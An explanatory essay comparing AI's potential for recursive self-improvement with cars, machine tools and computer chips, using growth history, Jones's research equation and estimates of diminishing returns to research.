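# Whether recursive self-improvement distinguishes AI from cars, electronics and other general-purpose technologies

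## What the comparison claims and how to test it

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). Each of the earlier technologies changed how people worked, travelled and kept house, yet income per person in the leading economies kept growing at about 2% a year through the twentieth century, doubling every 35 years. If AI is the same kind of technology, one might expect it to change daily life as much while growth stays near 2%.

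The usual argument that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies is that it can help improve itself, since software that does research can do research on software. This is called recursive self-improvement, meaning that a technology's own products do research that improves the technology. Whether it sets AI apart depends on whether cars, electronics and other earlier technologies did the same, and how strongly.

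### The argument from history

In outline, the sceptic reasons as follows:

1. Steam, electricity, cars and computers each looked revolutionary, and in many ways each was.
2. Through all of them, the trend growth of income per person in the world's richest economy never went above 3% a year.
3. AI is another technology of this kind.
4. So the sensible starting point is to expect growth in the same range from AI.

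Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, made the case in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). They treat the 3% ceiling as a baseline that a forecaster should abandon only on strong evidence. They grant that neither their essay nor the economics of growth rules out the old speculation that AI might improve itself and set off an economic singularity. But they expect AI to transform life as the internet did, by raising productivity and changing habits.

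The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, argues about timing instead. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), he recalls that in the late 1990s many people believed the old economic rules no longer applied because of the internet. Economists who had studied steam, electricity and personal computers answered that such technologies take decades to deliver their economic benefits, because firms must first reorganise their work and build up the equipment that goes with them. Hanson thinks those economists were basically right, and expects that AI, too, will take decades to affect GDP growth or the share of people who work. This is a weaker conclusion than the 3% ceiling, because a slow technology can still end up raising growth above any rate on record. Hanson does think that transformative AI will probably come eventually.

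Steam fits the slow pattern. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries at first made up a small part of the economy. Kishtainy adds that information technology produced larger gains than steam, and produced them faster, so the delay may be shrinking.

A pattern in past cases should be projected forward only if some cause explains it. Ramani and Wang take their cause from the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that the slowest-improving sector can hold back the whole economy. They imagine an economy that only writes articles and constructs buildings. Suppose that half its labour goes to each and that people want the two in fixed proportion. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster, the labour needed for one article and one building falls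 from 1 unit to 0.505, and total output roughly doubles. Construction is then a weak link, meaning a slowly improving task that the rest of production needs and that limits total output however much the other tasks improve.

Research also has weak links. In another example from The Gradient, each new scientific paper requires someone to summarise earlier papers and someone to pipette fluids into test tubes. If AI takes over the summarising, the pipetting still limits how fast papers can be produced. Ramani and Wang quote the economist Matt Clancy for a stronger version of this point, that automating most but not all of invention does not speed it up at all. If that is right, AI could do nine tenths of the research on AI and the argument from history would still hold.

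The industrial revolution, which came just before the period the ceiling covers, is an exception to it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) ranks the industrial revolution above any single technology because it started the self-sustaining growth that has continued since. The paper finds no later technological change with so broad an impact on long-run measures such as world output, and it counts electricity and the internal combustion engine among the lesser cases. Growth has therefore sped up once, so the 3% figure describes one era of economic history and is not a law. The sceptic still has some support, because that increase came from a cluster of changes.

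### What belongs in the class

The sceptic's comparison also depends on AI, cars and electricity being the same kind of thing. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in a paper that first circulated in 1992. They gave it three defining features: it spreads to most sectors, it improves over time and so keeps getting cheaper for its users, and it makes new goods and processes easier to invent and produce.

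Whether the motor car counts as a general-purpose technology depends on the definition. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give two in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The narrower requires a technology to have many uses across most of the economy, while the broader requires only wide use. Electricity meets both. The motor vehicle has a single generic use, transport, so it meets only the broader one, as do the railway, the aeroplane and the printing press. Bekar and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they want to study how several such technologies interact, and under that definition it is fair to compare AI with cars.

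Bekar and colleagues also deliberately leave economic growth out of their definition of a general-purpose technology. They include lasers, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use and many later inventions depend on, even though lasers fitted so easily into the existing economy that they caused no visible upheaval in the aggregate figures. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't predict its effect on growth. The sceptic's last step is an induction from a handful of cases, and it is only as strong as the similarity between those cases and AI in whatever drives growth.

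Steady growth is ambiguous evidence of how much a technology mattered. In newer models of general-purpose technologies, which Bekar and colleagues review, a technology can renew growth without causing a surge. Perhaps growth of 2% a year would have faded without electricity, and faded again later without the computer. If so, both inventions mattered enormously even though the growth rate stayed steady.

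The first characteristic on their list is that a general-purpose technology and its supporting technologies improve one another. For example, engineers use computers to develop and produce new chips, which go into better computers. Anyone who says that AI is different because it helps to improve itself has to explain how this differs from what computers already do.

AI may belong to a separate class of technology that economists call the invention of a method of invention. The phrase goes back to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 studied the spread of hybrid corn in the United States. Double-cross hybridisation was a way for seed producers to breed new varieties region by region, so its value lay in the later inventions it made possible, but it was confined to corn. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) therefore uses the term "general method of invention" for a research technique that many fields can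 use, combining Griliches's idea with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) suggests that AI may be one, and that it may affect how people invent more than it affects the efficiency of the existing economy. Kishtainy also calls AI a new method of invention, but finds one in the first industrial revolution too, in the new ways of turning scientific knowledge into useful products, so being a method of invention would not make AI unique.

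A method of invention does not necessarily improve itself. Hybridisation gave farmers better corn, but the better corn contributed nothing to the theory of hybridisation. Recursive self-improvement requires a technology to improve the research that produced it.

### The reply from self-improvement

The classic statement of the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell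 them how to control it. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes this passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's failed forecast that someone would more likely than not build such a machine before 2000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the term recursive self-improvement, and AI companies have since taken it up as a practical matter. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They write that AI has not reached that point and might never reach it, but could do so sooner than most institutions are ready for. If AI does reach it, Clark thinks each version of Claude, the company's AI model, could build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its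 own successors* (2026).

Good and Anthropic are not describing quite the same thing, and neither is the engineer who says that computers have been designing computers for decades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that writers use the term inconsistently. The uses they list come down to three strengths:

- Some contribution. The technology helps with its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.
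- Full automation. The technology carries out the whole process of its own improvement, which is the sense Favaro and Clark give the term. Cunningham and colleagues separate this from automatability, the point at which AI could match human researchers at equal cost. A laboratory might keep its human researchers after that point, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.
- Self-sustaining acceleration. Progress speeds up as the technology improves, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware.

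Their test for an intelligence explosion is even stricter, requiring capability to go to infinity in finite time. Other authors use the phrase more loosely for any very rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability that comes from AI doing AI research.

Much of the disagreement between sceptics and believers comes from switching between these senses. "Computers improved themselves too" is true if self-improvement means making some contribution, and "Nothing has ever improved itself before" may be true if it means full automation. Neither claim settles whether progress will accelerate, and even full automation does not guarantee that it will. Good goes straight from a machine that can design a better machine to an explosion, without considering how much better the next machine is and how much harder it is to design. If each improvement takes far more research than the last, a fully automated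 laboratory could slow down like any other. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, and an equation that economists devised for research in general shows how much it matters.

### An equation for research

The equation comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form it is

$$\dot{A} = L \times A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the performance of the technology, which might be calculations per dollar for a chip, or algorithmic efficiency for AI, meaning how little computation is needed to reach a given level of capability. $\dot{A}$ is how much performance rises in a year. $L$ is research labour, the amount of research being done at the time. $\beta$ (beta) measures diminishing returns, or how quickly improvement gets harder as the technology advances.

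Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate in proportional terms:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{L}{A^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ were zero, a research team of constant size would produce constant percentage growth forever. If $\beta$ is positive, the growth rate falls as performance rises, and only a growing team can hold it steady. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for industries from agriculture to semiconductors all put $\beta$ well above zero. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept adding researchers.

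A companion number, $r$, states the same thing as a return to research. It is the number of times performance doubles when the research put into a technology, counted cumulatively, doubles. In Jones's equation the cumulative research needed to reach a performance of $A$ grows in proportion to $A^{\beta}$. Doubling the research therefore multiplies performance by $2^{1/\beta}$, which is $1/\beta$ doublings, and so $r = 1/\beta$. (Researchers who work in parallel sometimes duplicate one another. A fuller version of the equation raises $L$ to a power below one to allow for that, which lowers $r$.)

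A high $r$ does not by itself make the growth rate of performance rise over time. If a technology has $\beta = 0.5$, then $r = 2$, and every doubling of cumulative research doubles performance twice. Even with this high return, the growth rate falls as performance rises if the human research team stays fixed.

Now let the technology supply its own research labour. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI and run on a fixed stock of hardware. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware runs twice as many artificial researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. Putting a constant times $A$ in place of $L$ gives

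$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \text{constant} \times A^{1-\beta}$$

The growth rate now rises with performance when $\beta$ is below 1, or equivalently when $r$ is above 1. In that case, each advance makes the next one harder to find, but it also adds more than enough researchers to compensate. The table shows how many years each successive doubling of performance takes if the first takes one year.

| Diminishing returns (β) | Return to research (r) | Fixed human team | Technology supplies all the research labour |
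|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

In the top row, the doubling times on the right shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but it is more a feature of the algebra than a forecast, since $\beta$ would have to stay at 0.5 forever. Good's argument leaves out the case in the bottom row, where machines do all the research and progress still dwindles, though more slowly than it would with a fixed team of people.

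The equation also distinguishes self-improvement from a method of invention. A research tool that makes every scientist three times as productive triples $L$ once. The growth rate jumps, then resumes its earlier decline from the higher level. For the growth rate to keep rising, the multiplier must keep growing with the technology.

Real cases lie between a team of people and a laboratory of machines. A simple model gives machine labour a weight $s$ in research, between 0 and 1, and human labour the rest, so that a 1% increase in machine labour raises total research effort by $s$%. With the number of people held fixed, growth then accelerates if $s \times r$ is above 1. If machines carry a weight of 0.3, $r$ must exceed 3.3, and as the weight approaches 1, the threshold falls towards the earlier value of 1. Clancy's claim that partial automation brings no acceleration is therefore too strong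 as a general rule. It holds when nothing can replace the remaining human tasks, because $s$ then falls towards zero as machine labour grows. How easily one kind of research work can replace another is therefore a crux of the disagreement, and the answer may differ from field to field.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for AI takes the same form. They multiply the return to research by how strongly research effort responds to better AI and how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms, and the product must exceed 1. Their rough calculation for 2026 puts it below 1. They also warn that these quantities can change as a technology advances, so even a real acceleration may not last.

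### Four questions for every case

The equation and the argument from history together suggest what to ask of each technology, whether it is the car, the chip or AI.

1. Does the product enter its own production? Lorries carry steel to lorry factories. A loop of this kind makes further copies cheaper, and can spread a technology quickly, but it leaves the design where it was. In the equation, $A$ does not move.
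2. Does the product enter the research that improves it, and for what share of the tasks? The share that machines do without a human is called research automation. It is easy to overstate, because a machine may perform nearly all the calculations in a design office while people still decide what to calculate and what to make of the result.
3. How fast do returns diminish? This is $\beta$, or equivalently $r$, and it decides whether a given degree of research automation can outrun the rising difficulty of the work.
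4. Did economic growth change? The measure is the trend in income per person at the frontier over decades, with the 3% ceiling as the mark to beat. Some forecasts for AI go much further, to explosive growth, meaning here an economy that grows about ten times faster than the recent norm.

The answer to the last question counts for or against AI only when considered with the answers to the others. If some past technology did most of the research on improving itself, at a high return, and growth still stayed at 2%, the sceptic would have a strong precedent. But if cars contributed almost nothing to research on cars, the steady growth of the motor age is weak evidence about AI, which might do nearly all of its own research.

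## The motor car and the machine tools that made it

Federal registration records show about 8,000 cars in the United States in 1900, 8 million in 1920 and 23 million in 1930, when the country had roughly 30 million households. By 1973 there were about 100 million. The car is a useful first case because it changed daily life greatly and economists have measured how much it improved.

### How much the car improved

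In 1906 every new car on the American market cost more than that year's output per person, $336, and the average price was nearly ten times that. By 1940 output per person had risen to $754, and 59 models cost that much or less. These figures come from *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry* (Raff and Trajtenberg, 1996).

Cars also improved between 1906 and 1940, so sticker prices understate how much the price of a comparable car fell. Raff and Trajtenberg collected prices and features for more than 11,000 car models from trade journals. They estimated how price varied with size, power and engineering, then calculated how the price of a car with the same features changed each year. In 1993 dollars, the price of a car of constant quality fell from $52,600 in 1906 to $8,100 in 1940, or about 5% a year. An inflation-adjusted dollar therefore bought 6.5 times as much car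 in 1940 as in 1906, which is 2.7 doublings.

Most of the improvement came early. With 1906 set at 100, the quality-adjusted price of cars was 52 in 1910, 23 in 1918, 15 in 1930 and still 15 in 1940. Raff and Trajtenberg joined their figures to the economist Robert Gordon's series for the decades after the Second World War and found that the vast majority of the fall over nearly eighty years came before the 1920s.

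Between 1906 and 1918, car prices fell by about 11% a year. Personal computer prices fell by 20% to 30% a year from 1982 to 1988, which Raff and Trajtenberg regard as the same stage in the computer's history. Car prices therefore fell perhaps half as fast as computer prices at first, which is still fast, but the bigger difference is that their decline soon stopped. If car prices had kept falling at their average rate for 1906–1940 for another fifty years, a car would have cost $582.

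The index counts every model equally, so it gives little weight to Ford's Model T despite its enormous sales, and the typical buyer probably gained more than the index shows. It also leaves out fuel economy, for which no broad data survive from those years. Prices include profits, so weaker competition may account for some of the later flatness. The number of manufacturers in the data fell from 224 in 1910 to 21 in 1940.

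### Sales, factories and roads

The Model T touring car cost $850 in 1909, and Ford built just over 10,000 Model Ts in the first model year, according to the Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *1909 Ford Model T Touring Car Drawn to Scale*. By 1925 the touring car cost $290 and Ford was building more than 1.9 million Model Ts a year, according to the museum's entry *1925 Ford Model T Roadster*.

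Much of the saving came from the moving assembly line. Ford's managers first tried it on the magneto, the part that made the spark for the engine. One worker needed about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto. When Ford divided the job among 29 workers, the time fell to 13 minutes and eventually to five. On 7 October 1913 Ford applied the method to the whole chassis, using a rope and windlass to drag it past 140 assemblers along a 150-foot line. This cut assembly time from 12½ hours to less than six, according to Ford's own history, *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant*. By early 1914 it had fallen to 93 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops*.

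The museum describes what followed as a feedback loop. Lower costs let Ford cut the price, the lower price brought in more buyers, and the larger volume made it worth looking for further savings. Raff and Trajtenberg explain that mass production was profitable only at very large volumes, and that a mass market appeared only when the price fell to about $500, a sixth of the earlier average. To start the loop, Ford therefore needed a small, stripped-down car and, at the same time, a new way of making it. In some years his cars sold for 40% less than their size and features would have predicted.

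Ford sold one basic Model T design, with minor variations, until 1927. For the industry as a whole, Raff and Trajtenberg attribute about 60% of the quality-adjusted price decline to cheaper manufacturing and 40% to better cars. They warn that the split is crude, since a simpler design can also make a car cheaper to build.

Cars and lorries also contributed directly to car production. Lorries carried parts to the factories, and by 1940 workers could drive to plants that no train or tram served. Governments used drivers' fuel taxes to pave more roads, which made cars more worth owning.

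All of these loops made cars cheaper or more useful, but none used a car to design the next car. The moving line gave buyers more car per dollar, which improved the technology in a broad sense, but Ford's staff worked it out themselves. The Model T contributed the revenue that paid them, as any successful product can. In the equation for research, revenue raises research labour ($L$) by letting firms hire more people, so progress still depends on a growing supply of engineers. The size of the market also limits revenue, and by 1930 there were already about three cars for every four households.

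### Machines that make machines

Machine tools come closer to self-improvement. A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or grinds metal into shape, such as a lathe, which turns a workpiece against a cutting edge, or a milling machine, which moves a workpiece against a rotating cutter. Machine tools are made of metal parts, so they can make parts for other machine tools, and successive tools can become more precise. For example, a long screw guides a lathe's cutting edge, and lathes also cut screws. A mechanic who corrects the errors in one screw can put the better screw into the next lathe, which then cuts more accurate screws.

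American firms used almost no machine tools in 1820. By 1930 the country's metalworking firms had about 1,050,000 of them (Thomson 2010, *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*). The standard account of how these tools improved is *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963). He explained that firearms, sewing machines, bicycles and cars are very different products, but they all require the same few operations on metal. He called this technological convergence. It meant that a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to others. Lathes built to shape bicycle hubs, for example, were later used to make crankpins for locomotives. *Technological Change in ICT* (Bresnahan 2019) applies the same idea to computing, emphasising the pool of knowledge that competing suppliers build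 up as they learn from their customers.

Car makers became the toolmakers' largest customers after 1900, buying 25% to 30% of their output. Knight, an engineer writing at the time, called the car industry the main force behind new machine-tool designs in *Production Grinding in the Automotive Industry* (1923). Better tools made cars better and cheaper, and car sales then paid for more tools. The engine's crankshaft is an example. It needs hard, accurately finished steel, and in the early years skilled workers spent about five hours finishing each one by hand. Charles Norton developed grinding machines at Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island toolmaker, before founding his own company. His 1900 design finished cylindrical parts 16 times faster than any earlier grinder, according to The Henry Ford's *Norton Cylindrical Grinder, 1900*. Thomson reports that Norton's crankshaft grinder cut the five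 hours of handwork to 15 minutes.

Some ideas also passed from the product to the tools. Rosenberg quotes a speaker at a 1921 engineering meeting who said that car makers had demanded automatic machines and also supplied many successful mechanisms for tool designers to borrow. The Colt revolver is an even neater example, because several of the machines that made it had their working parts arranged around a centre, as the revolver did.

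In each case, though, a person noticed the mechanism and decided how to use it. Thomson studied 773 American patents for metalworking lathes granted between 1836 and 1921. Where he could identify the inventor's occupation, people in technical trades, mostly machinists, held about four-fifths of the patents, and by the twentieth century about nine-tenths. Employees also took knowledge with them when they changed firms. Thomson traced 106 prominent employees of Brown and Sharpe and found that nearly 70% left for other firms. One of them, Henry Leland, became president of Cadillac.

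In Thomson's figures, lathe patents rose about sixfold between the early 1860s and 1900, while the number of people employed in making machine tools rose about thirtyfold. If better machine tools had made their inventors much more productive, one might expect patents to have grown faster than employment. This is weak evidence against such an effect, since most of those workers were not inventors and one patent may be worth a hundred others.

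### The argument from continuity

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, uses this history to argue that AI which improves AI would be no great break with the past. People have always built their newest tools with the best tools they already had. Some of those tools have long done work that no unaided person could, such as the calculations behind almost any modern machine. So far this has led to continued growth but no explosion. Vinding borrows part of the argument from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who says that large groups of people working with computers are already a superhuman intelligence that improves itself.

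Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes, take the opposite view. When an AI system improves itself, they write, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving." A lathe, by contrast, helps a machinist carry out a design faster and more accurately, but people still have to decide what to build. After a century of better lathes, machinists and engineers were still inventing the next ones.

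Vinding is right that machines have long contributed somewhat to their own improvement, but full automation would be new because the research workforce would grow as the machines got better.

Vinding also doubts that human programmers are the main thing holding back better machines, and the reply doesn't address this. He argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware and energy production would soon become the constraint, and the question would be whether the whole economy could grow explosively. The car offers some support. Norton's grinder made one operation twenty times faster and Ford's line made chassis assembly eight times faster, yet a dollar bought only 6.5 times as much car in 1940 as in 1906, even after allowing for better quality. Ford still had to buy steel, glass and rubber, and the tasks that improved slowly made up a growing share of the cost.

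### Physical ceilings

Improvement in cars slowed partly for physical reasons. A car has to move people of a fixed size through air and along a road, using the energy in a tank of fuel.

Driving faster takes much more energy because of air resistance. The power needed to overcome it rises with the cube of speed, so going twice as fast takes eight times the power. Since the journey takes half as long, that is four times as much energy per mile. Drivers' reaction times and bends in the road also limit speed. A Model T could reach about 45 miles an hour, and drivers on a modern American highway usually travel at less than twice that.

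Fuel efficiency has a stricter limit. For an idealised petrol engine, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes motion is

$$1 - c^{-0.4}$$

where $c$ is the compression ratio, or how tightly the engine squeezes the mixture of fuel and air before burning it. Raising $c$ from 4, roughly the Model T's figure, to 10, a common modern one, lifts the ideal share from 43% to 60%. Real engines do worse, because they lose energy to friction and heat. Vinding makes the same point about machines in general. He estimates that most machines, and most equipment for producing energy, already reach 15% to 40% of their maximum physical efficiency. A machine at 15% has fewer than three doublings left, and one at 40% has little more than one.

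A motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour, because drivers keep a gap of nearly two seconds. Once traffic reaches that limit, each extra car slows the others, so the spread of the car eventually makes every car less useful.

Computer chips have had much more room to improve than cars, because a transistor still works when it is made far smaller, while a car seat has to fit a person. The number of transistors on a leading chip has doubled roughly 25 times since 1971, whereas the amount of car a dollar could buy doubled 2.7 times between 1906 and 1940. These are different measures, but no choice of measure would close a gap that large.

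### What cars did for productivity

It is hard to tell how much cars and roads raised productivity, because a country that gets richer for other reasons also buys more cars and builds more roads. The economist John Fernald got around this problem in *Roads to Prosperity?* (1997) by comparing industries. If roads make businesses more productive, faster road building should help industries that use many vehicles more than industries that use few. There is no reason to expect that pattern if wealth leads to more roads but roads don't raise productivity.

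He tested this on 29 American industries from 1953 to 1989. He had no direct measure of how much each industry used the roads, so he used the share of its output that went to paying for vehicles. When road growth changed, productivity growth changed more in the vehicle-intensive industries. The result held when he grouped the industries differently and when he dropped groups one at a time.

His estimate implies that a 1% increase in the stock of roads raised output by about 0.35%. Since the stock grew by about 4% a year before 1973, roads added about 1.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth. After 1973 the stock grew by only 1% a year, and the contribution fell to about 0.4 points. Productivity growth in the whole private economy slowed by 1.3 points at the same time, so the end of the road-building boom could explain most of the average slowdown, though not why some industries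 did so much better than others after 1973.

Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that every dollar spent on roads added more than a dollar to output each year. Fernald doubts that new roads would still return that much. The interstate highway system was largely complete by 1973, and he argues that building one such network can be enormously productive but building a second is not. The published version of *Roads to Prosperity?* calls the gain from road building a "one-time, unrepeatable productivity boost". His results for the years after 1973 fit this view, since he could not rule out a normal return on new roads, or even no return. But those results are imprecise because road growth varied too little in that period. He also found that traffic congestion began to hurt productivity only after 1973.

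In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon makes a similar argument about a group of inventions that includes the car. Kishtainy summarises it as a claim that inventions such as electric lighting and running water were low-hanging fruit, and that few as good remain. Gordon finds that productivity grew about three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as afterwards. The economic historian Alexander Field, in *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), dates the fastest growth to the 1930s, when new roads let lorries work alongside the railways and let wholesalers and shops reorganise. Gordon gives more credit to the Second World War. In both accounts, the largest gains came decades after the first cars, much as factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor.

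### The four questions, answered for the car

Motor vehicles contributed to their own production on a large scale. Lorries and roads served the factories, and rising sales made cheaper methods worthwhile. This feedback helps to explain how the car spread so fast, but it lasted only while there were new buyers to find and useful roads to build.

Cars and machine tools contributed very little to the research that improved them. Machine tools helped engineers build and test new designs, but people did the designing. Even if machines had a weight of 0.1 in that research, which is a generous assumption, self-sustaining acceleration would have required a return to research above 10, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research doubled performance more than ten times. The car's performance doubled fewer than three times in 34 years.

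Returns to car research probably diminished very fast, although nobody has measured the research effort well enough to calculate $\beta$. The quality-adjusted price of cars hardly moved in the 1930s, while car makers went on paying engineers to improve their models. Some of the lack of change may reflect weaker competition, or improvements that the price index missed.

The trend in economic growth stayed within its familiar range. American income per person grew by about 2.5% a year between 1950 and 1973, when road building was adding most to productivity, and by about 2% a year over the following quarter-century. A technology can therefore contribute much to growth for decades without pushing it above 3%. But cars did almost none of the research on cars, so their record is a weak guide to a technology that does research on itself.

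## Computer chips designed with computers

Engineers design new computer chips on computers that contain earlier chips, which makes chips the closest earlier case to a technology that improves itself. The computer does part of the designing, which a lathe does not. Laurence Nagel, who wrote the first version of the circuit simulation program SPICE, called the relationship between computers and circuits symbiotic in *The Life of SPICE* (2004). He argued that without modern computers, engineers would still be designing the circuits of thirty years earlier, and that without modern circuits they would still be using computers from that time.

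### How computers entered chip design

A chip is a piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. In the 1960s, engineers designed a circuit with pencil and paper and cut the pattern for each layer of the chip out of red film. They shrank each pattern photographically to make a mask, the stencil that a factory uses to print the layer.

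Calculating a circuit's behavior by hand often gave wrong answers. Donald Pederson, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, found that simple formulas mispredicted real circuits and that different assumptions could yield different predictions for the same circuit, according to Hodges and Newton's memoir *Donald Oscar Pederson* (2006). Engineers could instead simulate the circuit on a computer, as IBM was doing by 1962, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SPICE developed*.

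A simulator turns the circuit into a set of equations. Wherever components meet, the current flowing in must equal the current flowing out, and each transistor has a formula that relates its current to the voltages around it. The program guesses the voltages, checks how far the currents are from balancing, and corrects the guess until they balance. Then it advances a tiny step in time and repeats the process.

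Pederson's group released the circuit simulator SPICE in 1972. On the university's mainframe, it could handle circuits of about 25 transistors. Nagel reported that by 2004, simulators in the same family could handle circuits a thousand times larger, mainly because computers had become much more powerful. Hodges and Newton wrote in 2006 that engineers used SPICE or one of its descendants at critical stages in designing nearly every chip in the world.

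Computers also took over layout, the job of deciding where everything goes. In 1966 James Koford and his colleagues at IBM were drawing circuit modules on graphical displays, checking them for errors and converting them automatically into mask patterns, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*. Koford then moved to the chip maker Fairchild, where he helped write programs to place components and route the wires between them. A good placement keeps the wires short. Even 20 components can be arranged in 20 positions in more than two quintillion ways, so such programs look for a good arrangement rather than the best one. By the 1980s chips had too many elements for anyone to position by hand, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*.

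Another advance was a design method devised by people. Until the late 1970s, a chip designer usually had to know a particular factory's process in detail. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox reduced that knowledge to a short list of rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. They stated each rule as a multiple of a single length, so designers could shrink an old layout when factories learned to print finer patterns. Their textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, opened chip design to engineers who had previously designed only whole computer systems. It also taught them to build chips from regular, repeated blocks, which suited automatic design tools.

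In the 1980s, companies began selling programs for logic synthesis. Until then, engineers had drawn a chip's logic gates, the small circuits that combine signals by rules such as "on only if both inputs are on". With logic synthesis, an engineer writes a description of what the chip should do, such as add two numbers when a certain signal arrives. The program translates the description into gates, much as a compiler translates source code into machine instructions. It also removes redundant gates and picks ready-made cells that are fast enough from the factory's library.

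The remaining task was verification, or checking the design before a factory makes it. Some programs check that the layout obeys the manufacturing rules, some check that the gates do what the text describes, and others run the design on test inputs. Mistakes that slip through are expensive. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong because a few entries were missing from a table, and Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips. Engineers can't test every case, since a chip with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so they have to choose what to test.

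### What stayed with the engineers

A leading chip now has around 100 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. A person placing one transistor a second, without stopping, would need more than 3,000 years to place them all. No recent chip could exist without earlier chips, and machines do almost all the design work, measured by the number of operations.

Chip-design software mostly performs operations that nobody would have attempted by hand. Engineers still decide what a chip is for, divide it into blocks, write the design description, balance speed against power and cost, and work out why a test failed. Some newer tools use machine learning, but each does one task in a process that people direct. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, for example, arranges the blocks on a chip.

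Chip design is also only part of the research behind better chips. Transistors shrink because physicists, chemists and engineers find new materials, better optics and more precise ways to etch silicon, and they have to test their ideas in factories and laboratories. Computers help with this work by modelling how a transistor will behave or steering the electron beam that draws a mask. Design software mainly lets engineers use the extra transistors that this research provides.

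Each generation of chips provided more computing power for designing the next, but much of the increase went into coping with more complex designs. In the early 1970s, SPICE could simulate a whole small chip, since many chips had only tens of transistors. By 2004, on Nagel's figures, chips had tens of millions of transistors and a simulator could handle about 25,000, or roughly a thousandth of a chip. Engineers therefore simulated small blocks in detail and then treated each block as a simple unit. The Computer History Museum credits synthesis, layout and verification tools with letting design productivity keep pace with chip complexity.

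### Moore's law and the researchers behind it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. This pattern became known as Moore's law, although it describes what companies achieved and is not a law of nature.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much research it took to keep up the pace. It adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from 1971 to 2014. For companies that also made other things, it estimates how much of the spending to count from the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. Dividing the total by the average income of male college graduates gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for. This method treats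 a dollar spent on laboratory equipment as a dollar spent on researchers, and it gives more weight to better-paid people.

The number of researchers rose 18-fold while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, meaning the percentage improvement per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Industry-wide estimates of this factor range from 8, using the narrowest measure of spending, to 26, using the broadest. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel was a small start-up in 1971 with 0.4% of the industry's research, so its history is a poor guide to the whole industry. Bloom and colleagues kept 18 as their main figure in the version they published in 2020.

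These numbers give $\beta$, the measure of diminishing returns in the equation for research. If growth is steady, $\beta$ is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. Doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year, so for chips $\beta$ is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, productivity grew about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell about 5% a year. The 2017 paper put $\beta$ for the economy at 3.4, and later work uses a revised 3.1.

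| What improves | β | Return to research (r) | Extra research needed for the same percentage gain after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times as much |
| Sales of listed American firms | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |
| Productivity of the whole economy | 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6 times |
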